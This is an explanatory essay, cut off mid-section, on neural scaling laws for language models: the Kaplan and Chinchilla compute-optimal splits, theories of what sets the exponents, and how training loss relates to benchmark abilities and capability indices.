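The formula is a dose-response curve, like the one a pharmacologist draws after giving groups of patients different amounts of a drug. The two doses are parameters and text, and the experimenters alone decide how much of each a model gets. The result applies to the kind of model in the experiment, meaning models with one architecture (the design of the network), one source of text and one recipe (the settings of the training procedure).

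### One budget, different losses

Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, so the total compute is C ≈ 6ND. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore buy a larger model only by training it on less text. The three runs below all cost the same, and the losses come from the C4 constants:

| Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 2.08 |
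| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.02 |
| 700 billion | 140 billion | 2.08 |

The differences look small because E makes up most of each loss value, but a developer who divided the budget well could reach a loss of 2.08 with less than a fifth of the compute.

Compute therefore has no single effect on the loss, just as total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease. The effect depends on how a developer divides the compute between model size and training data. Graphs of loss against compute show a single curve because they are drawn assuming the best split for each amount of compute.

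*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows how to find that split from the formula. Replace D with C/(6N), differentiate the loss with respect to N, and set the result to zero. This gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If α equals β, the best run is one where limited size and limited training add the same amount of loss. In the 70-billion-parameter run, they add almost equal amounts, 0.078 and 0.077. The best model size grows with compute C as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). With equal exponents, a is 0.5, so parameters and tokens should both grow as the square root of compute. The best number of tokens per parameter therefore stays constant, at about 20 with the C4 constants.

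### Two laws for the same question

The graphs that OpenAI published in 2020 come from a paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who also recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and the amount of text by the same factor, about 3.2. With a thousand times more compute, the model would be about 166 times larger under Kaplan's rule and about 32 times larger under Hoffmann's.

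Developers had largely followed the earlier advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Both groups had set N and D by experiment, so confounding of the usual kind could not explain the conflict. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found the explanation with more than 900 training runs, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first imitated Kaplan's setup and then corrected it step by step. The table shows their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages, where a is again the exponent that links the best model size to compute:

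| Change to the experiment | a | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's setup | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Drop the decay and tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

Kaplan and colleagues first obtained 0.88, then corrected for batch size and got 0.73, which roughly gives the factor of 5.5.

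The first correction is to count the compute used by the network's last layer, which produces the score for each possible next token. Kaplan's estimate left out this layer, which accounts for about 10% of the compute in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest, so the comparison between sizes was distorted.

The second concerns the *warmup*, an opening phase when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) rises gradually. Kaplan's warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. The best amount of training text for some small models was about that much or less, so they had to use extra text to finish the warmup. This made small models seem to need more text than they did, and made the best model size seem to rise more steeply with compute than it does.

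Kaplan's models processed about 524,000 tokens between updates, whatever their size, which allowed only a few hundred updates at the smallest budgets. For the last correction, Porian and colleagues chose a suitable batch size and learning rate for each model size, along with one further optimiser setting. This brought the exponent down to Hoffmann's value.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead attributed Kaplan's result to the schedule for lowering the learning rate during training. Porian and colleagues found that correcting this schedule barely changed the exponent, and they obtained 0.50 without lowering the learning rate. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) offers a related explanation, that Kaplan's result was extrapolated from runs that had not converged. That can't be the main reason, since Porian and colleagues did not train their models to convergence either.

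With the flawed setup, the estimated best model sizes in the imitation of Kaplan's experiment fitted a straight line with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. A close fit shows that the results follow a regular pattern, but a mistake that grows steadily as models get smaller will also produce one.

The episode also shows that "change the model size and leave everything else alone" is ambiguous. An experimenter can keep every setting at the same number, as Kaplan's group did with the warmup, or choose the best settings for each model. Similarly, a doctor can give every patient 500 mg of a drug or adjust the dose to each patient's weight. Apart from the error in counting compute, Kaplan's experiments gave a reasonable answer about fixed settings. But developers retune their settings when they build a larger model, so they needed the answer for well-tuned models.

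### A test at full size, and current practice

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. This was strong evidence for the causal reading, because the researchers acted on the law with about 190 times the compute of their largest equal-compute experiment, and the result was in the direction the law predicted.

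Chinchilla's success shows that Gopher was too large for its training text, but it doesn't show exactly where the best split lies. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the split in three ways, and their fitted formula put the best size for Gopher's budget at only 40 billion parameters. When they repeated their equal-compute experiments on C4, the estimate was 73 billion.

Developers no longer treat either rule as a guide to building a finished product. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers also pay to run a model each time a customer uses it, so they train some small models, which cost less to run, on far more text than the rule recommends. In the table of equal budgets above, the 7-billion-parameter model has a slightly worse loss than the 70-billion-parameter one but needs roughly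 a tenth of the computation per token.

Researchers have also learned to account for training settings. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) varies the settings as well as N and D, keeps only the run with the lowest loss for each pair of N and D, and fits the formula to those runs. The resulting curve shows how loss changes when a developer changes the size and retunes the settings. Its accuracy depends on how thorough the search for settings is. If the search is thorough for small models and hasty for large ones, the curve will make large models look worse than they are.

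### The causes and the law

The causes of a model's loss are its size, the text it trains on and the training recipe. The scaling law describes how much size and text affect the loss when everything else stays the same, but it is not itself a cause. A developer can lower the loss by adding parameters, but cannot change the exponent α directly. To change α, if it can change at all, a developer would have to alter the data, architecture or recipe and then fit the curve again.

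This distinction matters most for the constants, which are not fixed features of the world because each summarises everything the experimenters did not vary. If a team switches from web pages to computer code, E will change because code and ordinary prose are not equally predictable. Researchers dispute whether α and β would change too, and the answer affects how much a developer can hope to gain from better data. A change in A or B moves the curve up or down, while a change in an exponent alters how much each later increase in scale reduces the loss.

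Even the measured exponents are uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues reported α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 for their main dataset. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) cites a statistical reanalysis by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues that gave 0.35 and 0.37, each with an error of about 0.02. Ten times as much text cuts the third term of the formula to 52% of its former size if β is 0.28, and to 43% if β is 0.37.

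### Exponents from the shape of the data

One family of theories traces the exponents to the data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) starts from the idea that real data vary in fewer ways than their raw format allows. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but such photographs differ mainly in relatively few ways, such as angle, lighting and the shape of the features. Mathematicians describe such data as lying on a *manifold*, a smooth surface of d dimensions inside a space with many more dimensions.

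A trained model does well on a new example if its training data included similar ones, so its error depends on how far the new example is from the nearest training example. Halving the gaps between training examples takes about twice as many examples if they lie on a line, four times as many on a flat surface, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. With D training examples, the typical gap shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the model approximates a smooth function by joining straight pieces, the loss falls roughly as D^(−4/d). On this account, an exponent of 0.35 would correspond to data with about 11 dimensions.

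Bahri and colleagues found that this relation held well for artificial data whose dimension they had set, but it was less clear for standard image collections. Switching to another image dataset or adding noise to the images strongly affected the exponent, but merging the categories that the model had to recognise, such as "cat" and "dog" into "animal", did not. These experiments support a causal link from the input data to the exponent, at least for images. Bahri and colleagues also found a different regime, in which the exponent is 1 whatever the data or architecture. It occurs, for instance, when a small model has so much data that extra examples only average out the remaining noise.

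Brill derives the exponents from percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly placed points on a grid join into clusters. He treats each cluster as a separate skill that a model must learn. At the critical density where a giant cluster is about to form, cluster sizes follow a power law, and in a space of many dimensions the k-th largest cluster's size is proportional to 1/k². A training set of D examples will probably include one from the k-th largest cluster only if D/k² is at least about 1, so the model learns roughly the √D largest clusters. The remaining clusters have a combined size of about 1/√D, which gives a data exponent of 0.5.

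Both published estimates for language models are below 0.5. Brill concludes that models could learn more efficiently from data. That may be right, but if a shortfall counts as room for improvement, the theory is hard to refute with measurements of existing models. Brill's experiments agreed well with the theory, but they used a simple nearest-neighbour method on simulated clusters rather than language.

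### Exponents from the statistics of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, make a sharper prediction. They calculate the data exponent from two measured properties of a body of text, with no constants left to adjust:

- γ describes how fast extra context stops helping. A perfect predictor that sees only the last n tokens has a loss that exceeds its eventual minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−γ).
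- δ (β in their own notation) describes how fast the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart is proportional to n^(−δ).

A model can learn to use a correlation only if it stands out from chance. In D tokens of training text, chance produces correlations of about 1/√D. Real ones therefore remain detectable up to a distance n* at which (n*)^(−δ) = D^(−1/2), so n* = D^(1/(2δ)). If the model quickly learns to make good use of all the context within that distance, the remaining excess loss depends only on the context beyond it:

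L − E ∝ (n*)^(−γ) = D^(−γ/(2δ))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and δ is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. A model trained on 100 times as much text should be able to use about 14 times as much context, and its excess loss should fall to 43% of its former value. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141.

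Cagnetta and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer, the standard architecture for language models, from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents overlapped with the predicted ones over most of the range. For TinyStories, the agreement held when they fitted up to 10 of the first 12 points on the learning curve, and for WikiText it held for all 8.

This is impressive, because curve-fitting alone can't produce a correct exponent in advance. But the test was small, with one prediction for each of two datasets, and the uncertainty on the WikiText figure is nearly a fifth of its value. The models used only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas commercial models can take in more than 100,000 at once and train on trillions. γ is also not quite a measurement of text alone, since Cagnetta and colleagues had to use trained language models to estimate it, though they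 checked that models of several different designs gave consistent values.

In their theory, the exponent also depends on architecture. The theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use nearby context. That assumption should fail for shallow networks, which would then have worse exponents. In some artificial languages, a different type of deep network does better than transformers. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore claim only that the text fixes the exponent for a class of deep networks that includes today's language models.

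### Exponents that data cannot change

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that for current language models the exponents are fixed and only the coefficients vary. Better data or a better architecture could make A and B smaller, but it would leave α and β at about one-third. They trace this to three features of language models:

- A language model converts its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. As the model grows more confident, the training signal through softmax weakens, and the extra loss shrinks only as the cube root of training time.
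- A network represents far more concepts than it has dimensions to hold them, so the concepts interfere with one another. This error is inversely proportional to the network's width.
- Many layers make similar small corrections, so their errors average out. This error is inversely proportional to the number of layers.

The exponent for model size follows from the exponents for width and depth. The number of parameters, N, is proportional to the width squared times the number of layers. If a developer keeps the network's proportions constant, N grows as the cube of the width, so an error proportional to 1/width is proportional to N^(−1/3). The exponent for data follows from the exponent for training time if each training step uses new text, because training time and the amount of data, D, then rise together.

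With its exponents held at the theoretical values, Liu and Gore's version of the formula matched losses from three families of models well. When they let the exponent for training time vary in four models of one family, they obtained values between 0.31 and 0.37. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which studies models that learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token, is also consistent with their view. It reports exponents similar to those of ordinary language models, but the best split of the budget uses 2.2 to 6.7 times more text.

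None of this tests the claim directly. Showing that an exponent of one-third fits the data is weaker evidence than showing that other exponents don't, and Liu and Gore excluded runs with too little training, where they did not expect the formula to hold. More importantly, the three families differ in data, architecture and training recipe at once, and nobody deliberately changed the text's statistics to see whether the exponent would change. Bahri and colleagues did change the data, and the exponents changed, but they used images.

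### The experiment that would separate them

The measured exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 and one-third need not conflict. Liu and Gore suggest that the statistics of text govern the early stage of training, when a model's predictions are still vague, and that softmax governs the later stage. Each theory would then hold over its own range. But the theories still predict different results if someone changed the statistics of the text and trained a model well beyond the early stage.

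A researcher could find out by using artificial languages. Cagnetta and colleagues point to synthetic datasets in which γ and δ can vary independently. Suppose one language has γ = 0.30 and another has γ = 0.45, while δ is 0.90 in both. Their formula predicts data exponents of about 0.17 and 0.25. With 1,000 times as much training text, the excess loss should fall to about 32% of its starting value in the first language and 18% in the second. If Liu and Gore are right about the later stage, it should fall to about 10% in both, although the two curves may start at different heights. The architecture and tuning would have to be equally good for both languages, or the experiment would repeat Kaplan's mistake.

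Another advantage of artificial languages is that researchers may be able to calculate E exactly for a language they designed. Nobody knows the true entropy of English, and an error in E distorts the estimated exponent, which describes how L − E shrinks.

A related experiment would separate two quantities that the symbol D combines, the amount of distinct text and the number of updates. These rise together in ordinary large-scale training because a model sees almost every passage only once, so even perfectly controlled runs of this kind cannot show which of them lowers the loss. Cagnetta and colleagues attribute the improvement to distinct text, which makes fainter correlations detectable. Liu and Gore attribute it mainly to further updates and suggest that developers could reuse text once they have enough variety. A researcher could test this by repeating a fixed body of text for more and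 more updates, and the answer matters to any company running short of new text.

### Kepler, Boyle and the loss law

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares scaling laws with the laws of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and others. Scientists first found those laws as regularities in measurements and discovered the deeper explanations later. Simon and colleagues expect deeper explanations to follow for neural networks too, though they acknowledge that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. They describe the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as progress towards an answer.

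The loss law resembles Boyle's law more than Kepler's, because researchers set N and D and measure the resulting loss. Kepler found that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun, but he had to rely on observation because he could not move a planet. Boyle's law states that the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume at a fixed temperature, and an experimenter can check it by changing the volume with a piston.

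The comparison is weaker in generality. Kepler's exponent is the same for every planet, and Boyle's law holds for most gases under ordinary conditions, including air and helium. But the constants of the loss law come from one architecture, dataset and recipe. Hooke's law may be a better match. The force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the extension, but the stiffness has to be measured for each spring, and any spring deforms permanently if pulled too hard. If Liu and Gore are right, the loss law is closer to Kepler's than it now appears, because its exponents are universal, though its coefficients depend on the case.

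Lists of famous laws leave out the regularities that failed. The Titius–Bode rule for the spacing of the planets fitted Uranus when Herschel discovered it in 1781, but it put Neptune almost 30% too far from the Sun. In AI, Kaplan's rule for dividing compute failed too. Simon and colleagues themselves warn that most large-scale measurements of neural networks do not follow a simple, general law. Empirical laws in physics have sometimes preceded a theory, but that doesn't show that the scaling law for training loss will get one.

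A theory would also help show where the loss law fails, as molecular theory does for the gas law. Without one, researchers can only find out by training larger models.

### How far the causal reading holds

Model size and the amount of training text pass the first of the four tests because a researcher can set either one. They also pass the second because the curve comes from experiments that vary them, rather than from observations of models other people built. As the dispute over Kaplan's rule shows, this holds only if the researcher retunes the training recipe for each model size.

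The third test is whether the loss depends on how N and D reach their values. N largely passes. A developer can add parameters by making a network wider or deeper, and Liu and Gore estimate that the choice makes little difference within broad limits. When the width is between 20 and 180 times the number of layers, the loss exceeds its best value by less than 5% of the part that scaling can remove. D passes only if the extra tokens are new text from the same mixture, because the formula has no term for other kinds of text or for repeated passages. Compute passes only if the developer also states how to divide it between N and D.

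The fourth test concerns range. The formula has direct support for models from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and Chinchilla supports the rule for dividing compute at a much larger budget. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the best model size begin to bend away from a straight line as compute grew, which a pure power law does not allow. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts the losses of larger runs poorly, and that its predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens. The law is therefore safer for choosing between a larger model and more text than for predicting the exact loss of a run far larger than any used to fit it.

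## From training loss to abilities

Forecasts about AI usually concern abilities, such as whether next year's models will repair software without help. The loss law only relates a model's size and the amount of its training text to its error in predicting the next token. Forecasting abilities requires a second relation, between that error and scores on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The first relation comes from experiments, but researchers often fit the second across models that other people trained, and nobody controlled how those models differed.

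### Scaling laws without training runs

The best-known work of this kind is by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected 77 public models from 21 families, such as Meta's Llama 2, which comes in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect each model's scores on eight benchmarks, covering subjects such as general knowledge, school mathematics and programming. Then find the few weighted sums of scores, or *factors*, that account for most of the differences between models. The first factor, roughly an average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together for about 97%.
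2. Within each family f, fit a straight line between a factor S and the logarithm of training compute C, so that S = θ_f·log C + ν_f. The slope θ_f and starting level ν_f differ between families. For the first factor, these lines had an R² above 0.9.
3. Use the factors to predict scores on a harder task, with an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100%.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. The predictions were accurate for four tasks, including unscrambling words, that other researchers had called *emergent*, meaning that the ability seems to appear suddenly as models grow. The method also predicted GPT-4's results on tasks that require many actions in a row from weaker models' results alone. Ruan and colleagues published some formulas in advance and later checked them against 20 newer models.

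Training compute on its own predicted the four emergent tasks much less accurately, probably because developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. The successful predictions therefore used scores on some tests to predict scores on others. Such predictions can help someone decide whether a new model is worth trying on a difficult task, but they do not show how to build a better one. Ruan and colleagues use causal language when they describe programming ability as "driving" performance on tasks with many actions. Their regression gives programming scores a large weight, which makes those scores good predictors, but they did not test whether more training on code would improve performance on those tasks.

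### What a bigger budget buys

The risk of confounding is greatest when someone ignores families and fits one line to all developers' models. Better-funded developers can afford both more compute and better data. In the invented example below, a tenfold increase in compute always adds 8 points to a model's score, and each step up in data quality adds 6.

| Developer | Data quality | Smaller model: compute, score | Larger model: compute, score |
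|---|---|---|---|
| University | 0 | 10²¹, 20 | 10²², 28 |
| Start-up | 1 | 10²², 34 | 10²³, 42 |
| Large company | 2 | 10²³, 48 | 10²⁴, 56 |

The best straight line through all six models rises by 12.4 points for each tenfold increase in compute. It fits well, with an R² of 0.96, but it overstates the effect of compute by more than half. If the university used the line to plan a model with 10²³ operations, it would expect a score of about 44 but get 36, because a grant for more chips would not improve its data.

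Giving each family its own starting level, as Ruan and colleagues do in their second step, recovers the true figure of 8 here. This works only if data quality is the same within a family. If the large company kept its best text for its largest model, the slope within the family would also be too steep. Ruan and colleagues concede that models in one family may differ in how efficiently they use compute, and that some models may have seen benchmark questions during training.

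The bias can also run the other way. Microsoft's small Phi models score unusually well for their training compute. Ruan and colleagues suggest this is because the compute figures leave out the compute other models used to generate Phi's training text. Adding many such models at the low end of the graph would make the line too flat.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated the link between loss and abilities by experiment. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). The points followed a curve of the form

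L_task = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

where E_text and E_task are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of material, and K and κ are fitted constants.

They then changed the ingredients of training and checked whether the new models stayed on the same curve. If they do, the ingredient affects the task only by raising or lowering the general loss. If they land on a new curve, the ingredient has changed how well a model with a given general loss performs the task.

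| Ingredient | What they compared | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | FineWeb-Edu, C4, versions of The Pile | Large |
| Tokeniser, which splits text into tokens | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 | Minor |
| Architecture | Transformers (Llama, GPT) and Mamba, a different design | Slight |
| Model size | Various depths and widths | Negligible |
| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
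| Optimiser settings | Learning rate, its schedule and weight decay | Negligible |

Two of their Llama models show how much the training text matters. Both had 417 million parameters and were trained on about 8 billion tokens, one on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational value, and the other on C4. Both had an average loss of 3.58 across five collections of general text, but on benchmark answers the FineWeb-Edu model averaged 4.04 and the C4 model 4.78. The FineWeb-Edu model therefore gave a typical token of a correct answer about twice the probability that the C4 model did (e^0.74 ≈ 2.1).

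For a fixed body of training text, general loss comes close to meeting Woodward's condition of conditional irrelevance: at a given loss, it makes little difference to the model's abilities whether the developer used a larger model or longer training. The condition fails across different bodies of text, so a developer who lowers the loss by switching to new data can't use the old curve to predict the gain in ability.

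This is stronger evidence than a fit across public models, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues controlled many of the variables themselves. But the models they trained had at most about 420 million parameters, and they lacked the computing power to train every combination. Some comparisons of text, tokeniser and architecture rely on public models, which may differ in other ways. One set of public models deviated from the expected curve, possibly because its developers had used the same parameters in the first and last layers.

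These experiments also measure a loss rather than accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the Mamba models followed the curve closely but never did better than guessing.

### From associations to a mixture experiment

To choose which text to buy, a developer needs to know how each kind affects a model's abilities. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) estimated how eight kinds of text, such as code, books and mathematics, affect results on 11 benchmarks. The study used 52 public models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters, and let the data exponent in the loss formula depend on the mix of text.

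The differences were large for HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. In one set of models, the data exponent was 0.45 with the full mix of text and 0.18 when the developers removed the code. Ten times as much text therefore cuts the part of the loss due to limited data to 35% of its former size with the full mix, but only to 66% without the code. These exponents concern the loss on one kind of task, so they don't settle the dispute over whether text can change the exponents for ordinary training loss.

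Hamidieh and colleagues call their coefficients associations, not causal effects. Thirty of the 52 models came from a project that had deliberately removed particular kinds of text, so the evidence is better than unrelated commercial models would provide. Even so, models with more parameters tended to have more training tokens (a correlation of 0.62), and very different values of the data exponent fitted almost equally well if the exponent for model size changed to compensate. The mixes of text varied in only about two independent ways. Books, legal text and science tended to appear together, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

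They then began to test the causal reading. For each of three benchmarks, they used the coefficients to design the mixtures that should work best and worst, and trained new models on both and on a balanced mixture. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. The figures below are losses on the correct answers, in bits per byte of text, so lower is better.

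| Benchmark | Parameters | Balanced | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 30 million | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| HumanEval | 150 million | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K | 30 million | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| GSM8K | 150 million | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| IFEval | 30 million | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
| IFEval | 150 million | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst one in all six comparisons. However, the balanced mixture beat the predicted best one for IFEval at the smaller size, and lost to the predicted worst one for GSM8K at the larger size. The coefficients passed a real test for programming, but the differences for following instructions are so small that a developer would be unwise to spend much money on them. The test also changed several kinds of text at once, so it supports the recommended mixtures more than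 any single coefficient. Hamidieh and colleagues say the results need checking in larger models.

### How a smooth average hides uneven tasks

Training loss can fall smoothly while performance on some tasks stalls or gets worse. One reason is that the loss is an average over many kinds of token. Suppose a developer enlarges a model with the following results:

| Kind of token | Share of text | Loss before | Loss after |
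|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday prose | 90% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Code | 9% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Answers to trick questions | 1% | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| All tokens | 100% | 1.965 | 1.880 |

The average improves, although the model has learned nothing new about code and has become worse at trick questions. The decline on trick questions could happen if people often write down the wrong answer, because a model that predicts their writing more accurately would then be wrong more often.

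A second reason is that many tasks give no credit for being nearly right. If an answer has ten tokens and the model independently gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰, which is 0.1% when p is 0.5, 11% when p is 0.8 and 60% when p is 0.95. So a steady improvement in p looks like a sudden new ability. In the data of Hamidieh and colleagues, 55% of the models solved no HumanEval problems, even though their losses on the correct programs varied.

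In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

They also found that the conclusion can depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. In one comparison, some models were trained on C4 and others on RedPajama, another large collection of text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for everyday descriptions, the two groups followed the same curve when their scores were plotted against loss on C4. When the same scores were plotted against loss on computer programs, C4 seemed to be the much better training text. On a different benchmark, changing only the loss measure reversed which training text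 looked better.

A more flexible method can predict many of the uneven tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan et al., 2026) trained a small neural network on the histories of other models' training runs. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of the run with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The usual S-shaped curves had an error of 3.56 points, even though they used the true average loss at each later stage.

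About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the fixed curve with a network that used the history of accuracy on each task. The other 10% came from giving the network the losses on individual tokens. Adding average loss to the history of accuracy did not improve the predictions. This suggests that averaging discards useful information, but that assuming one curve shape for every task hurts the predictions more.

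Hu and colleagues hope that such networks will eventually let developers test architectures and mixtures of text without training real models. That would require causal knowledge. Their network learned how training runs usually continue, and it can help developers choose between two runs that have already begun. But using a mixture unlike any in the training histories is an intervention that the data may not cover.

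### One number for general ability

Some forecasters combine many benchmarks into one number instead of treating tasks separately. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, does this with 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, *item response theory*, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

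Epoch estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark. In its basic form, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·(C − D)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27%, one at 140 should score 50% and one at 150 should score 73%. Epoch can also compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, through other models whose scores link the benchmarks.

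Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number". The value depends on a convention that sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ because modelling assumptions determine how much improvement counts as one point. A rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

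A natural causal reading is that each model has a general ability that produces its scores. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly describes benchmarks as instruments that respond more to some capabilities than to others. The index can't be the cause of the scores, because Epoch calculates it from them. A developer could raise the index by training a model on leaked test questions, without improving the model's general ability.

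Epoch AI's method does not establish that a single ability lies behind the index, because it assumes one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* states that its core idea is to assume one capability number per model, like a chess player's rating. The strong first factor that Ruan and colleagues found doesn't establish a single ability either. Suppose that skill in mathematics depended only on mathematical text, and skill in reading only on novels. Rich developers would buy more of both, so the two scores would rise together across models and a general factor would appear, even though neither skill helped the other.

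Experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues test more directly whether one ability produces all the benchmark scores. If it did, a change in training that raised it should improve every score. When they trained a 417-million-parameter Llama model on FineWeb-Edu instead of C4, its loss on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, fell from 5.33 to 2.24, but its loss on HellaSwag rose slightly, from 2.95 to 3.02. One ability can't easily explain these opposite changes, though the models were small and the experiments measured loss instead of accuracy.

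Other analysts have therefore measured more than one ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rates each model on four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. It also cites an analysis in which Epoch found a second pattern in the scores and named it "Claudiness", after Anthropic's models.

The index is best read as a summary, which works because most of what developers do to improve a model raises many scores at once. It is useful for comparing models but a poor guide for a company that wants to improve one skill, since two models with the same index may need quite different training to improve that skill.

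### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train. If so, ability does not depend only on total training compute.

A likely explanation is that OpenAI used the compute differently. GPT-4.5 depended mainly on a very large pretraining run, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-5 relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The same amount of compute can improve ability more in one stage than in the other, so total compute has no single effect on ability, just as it has no single effect on the loss.

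The case does not show that compute is unimportant, because GPT-5's training procedure might well have produced an even better model with GPT-4.5's budget. In the equation Ruan and colleagues fitted, the two models would belong to different families with different slopes and starting levels, so the newer family can beat the older one with less compute. This is a problem for forecasters, who cannot infer the next family's slope and starting level from the last family's curve.

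The estimates are also uncertain, since OpenAI has published neither figure. One commenter on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that training compute data are much scarcer for closed models. Anyone relating the index to compute must therefore rely on guesses for many of the strongest models.

### Do scaling laws cover only prediction error?

In 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, to forecasts that extend scaling laws to future abilities. They argued that these laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word. Users care about new abilities, and the two saw no regularity that would guarantee more of them. They thought developers might manage a few more tenfold increases in scale, or might already have reached the limit.

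Abilities did not level off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had just come out when they wrote, scores 130 on Epoch's index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. On the invented benchmark above, those scores would correspond to 27%, 73% and about 94%.

This is strong evidence against an early plateau but weaker evidence that larger scale caused the rise. Developers changed their data and training methods over the same two years, and GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 without using more total compute. The narrower claim that a law for loss is not a law for abilities has held up well. Lourie and colleagues' 28 irregular tasks support it, as do the models in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' study that had equal losses on general text but unequal losses on benchmark answers.

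The claim that emergence follows no law was too strong. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in a footnote that new abilities would be predictable if someone found a measure that changes smoothly, though they thought finding one would be difficult. Ruan and colleagues had such a measure for their four tasks. But to apply it to a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster must first predict the model's factor scores from its compute. The evidence for that step comes from model families whose developers kept the training recipe much the same.

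## Trends over calendar time

Forecasters can extend the line on METR's time-horizon chart without knowing how much compute the next model will use or how its developer will train it. But a model's release date has no effect on what it can do, so the reliability of the extended line depends on what else was changing over the same period.

### From tasks to a trend line

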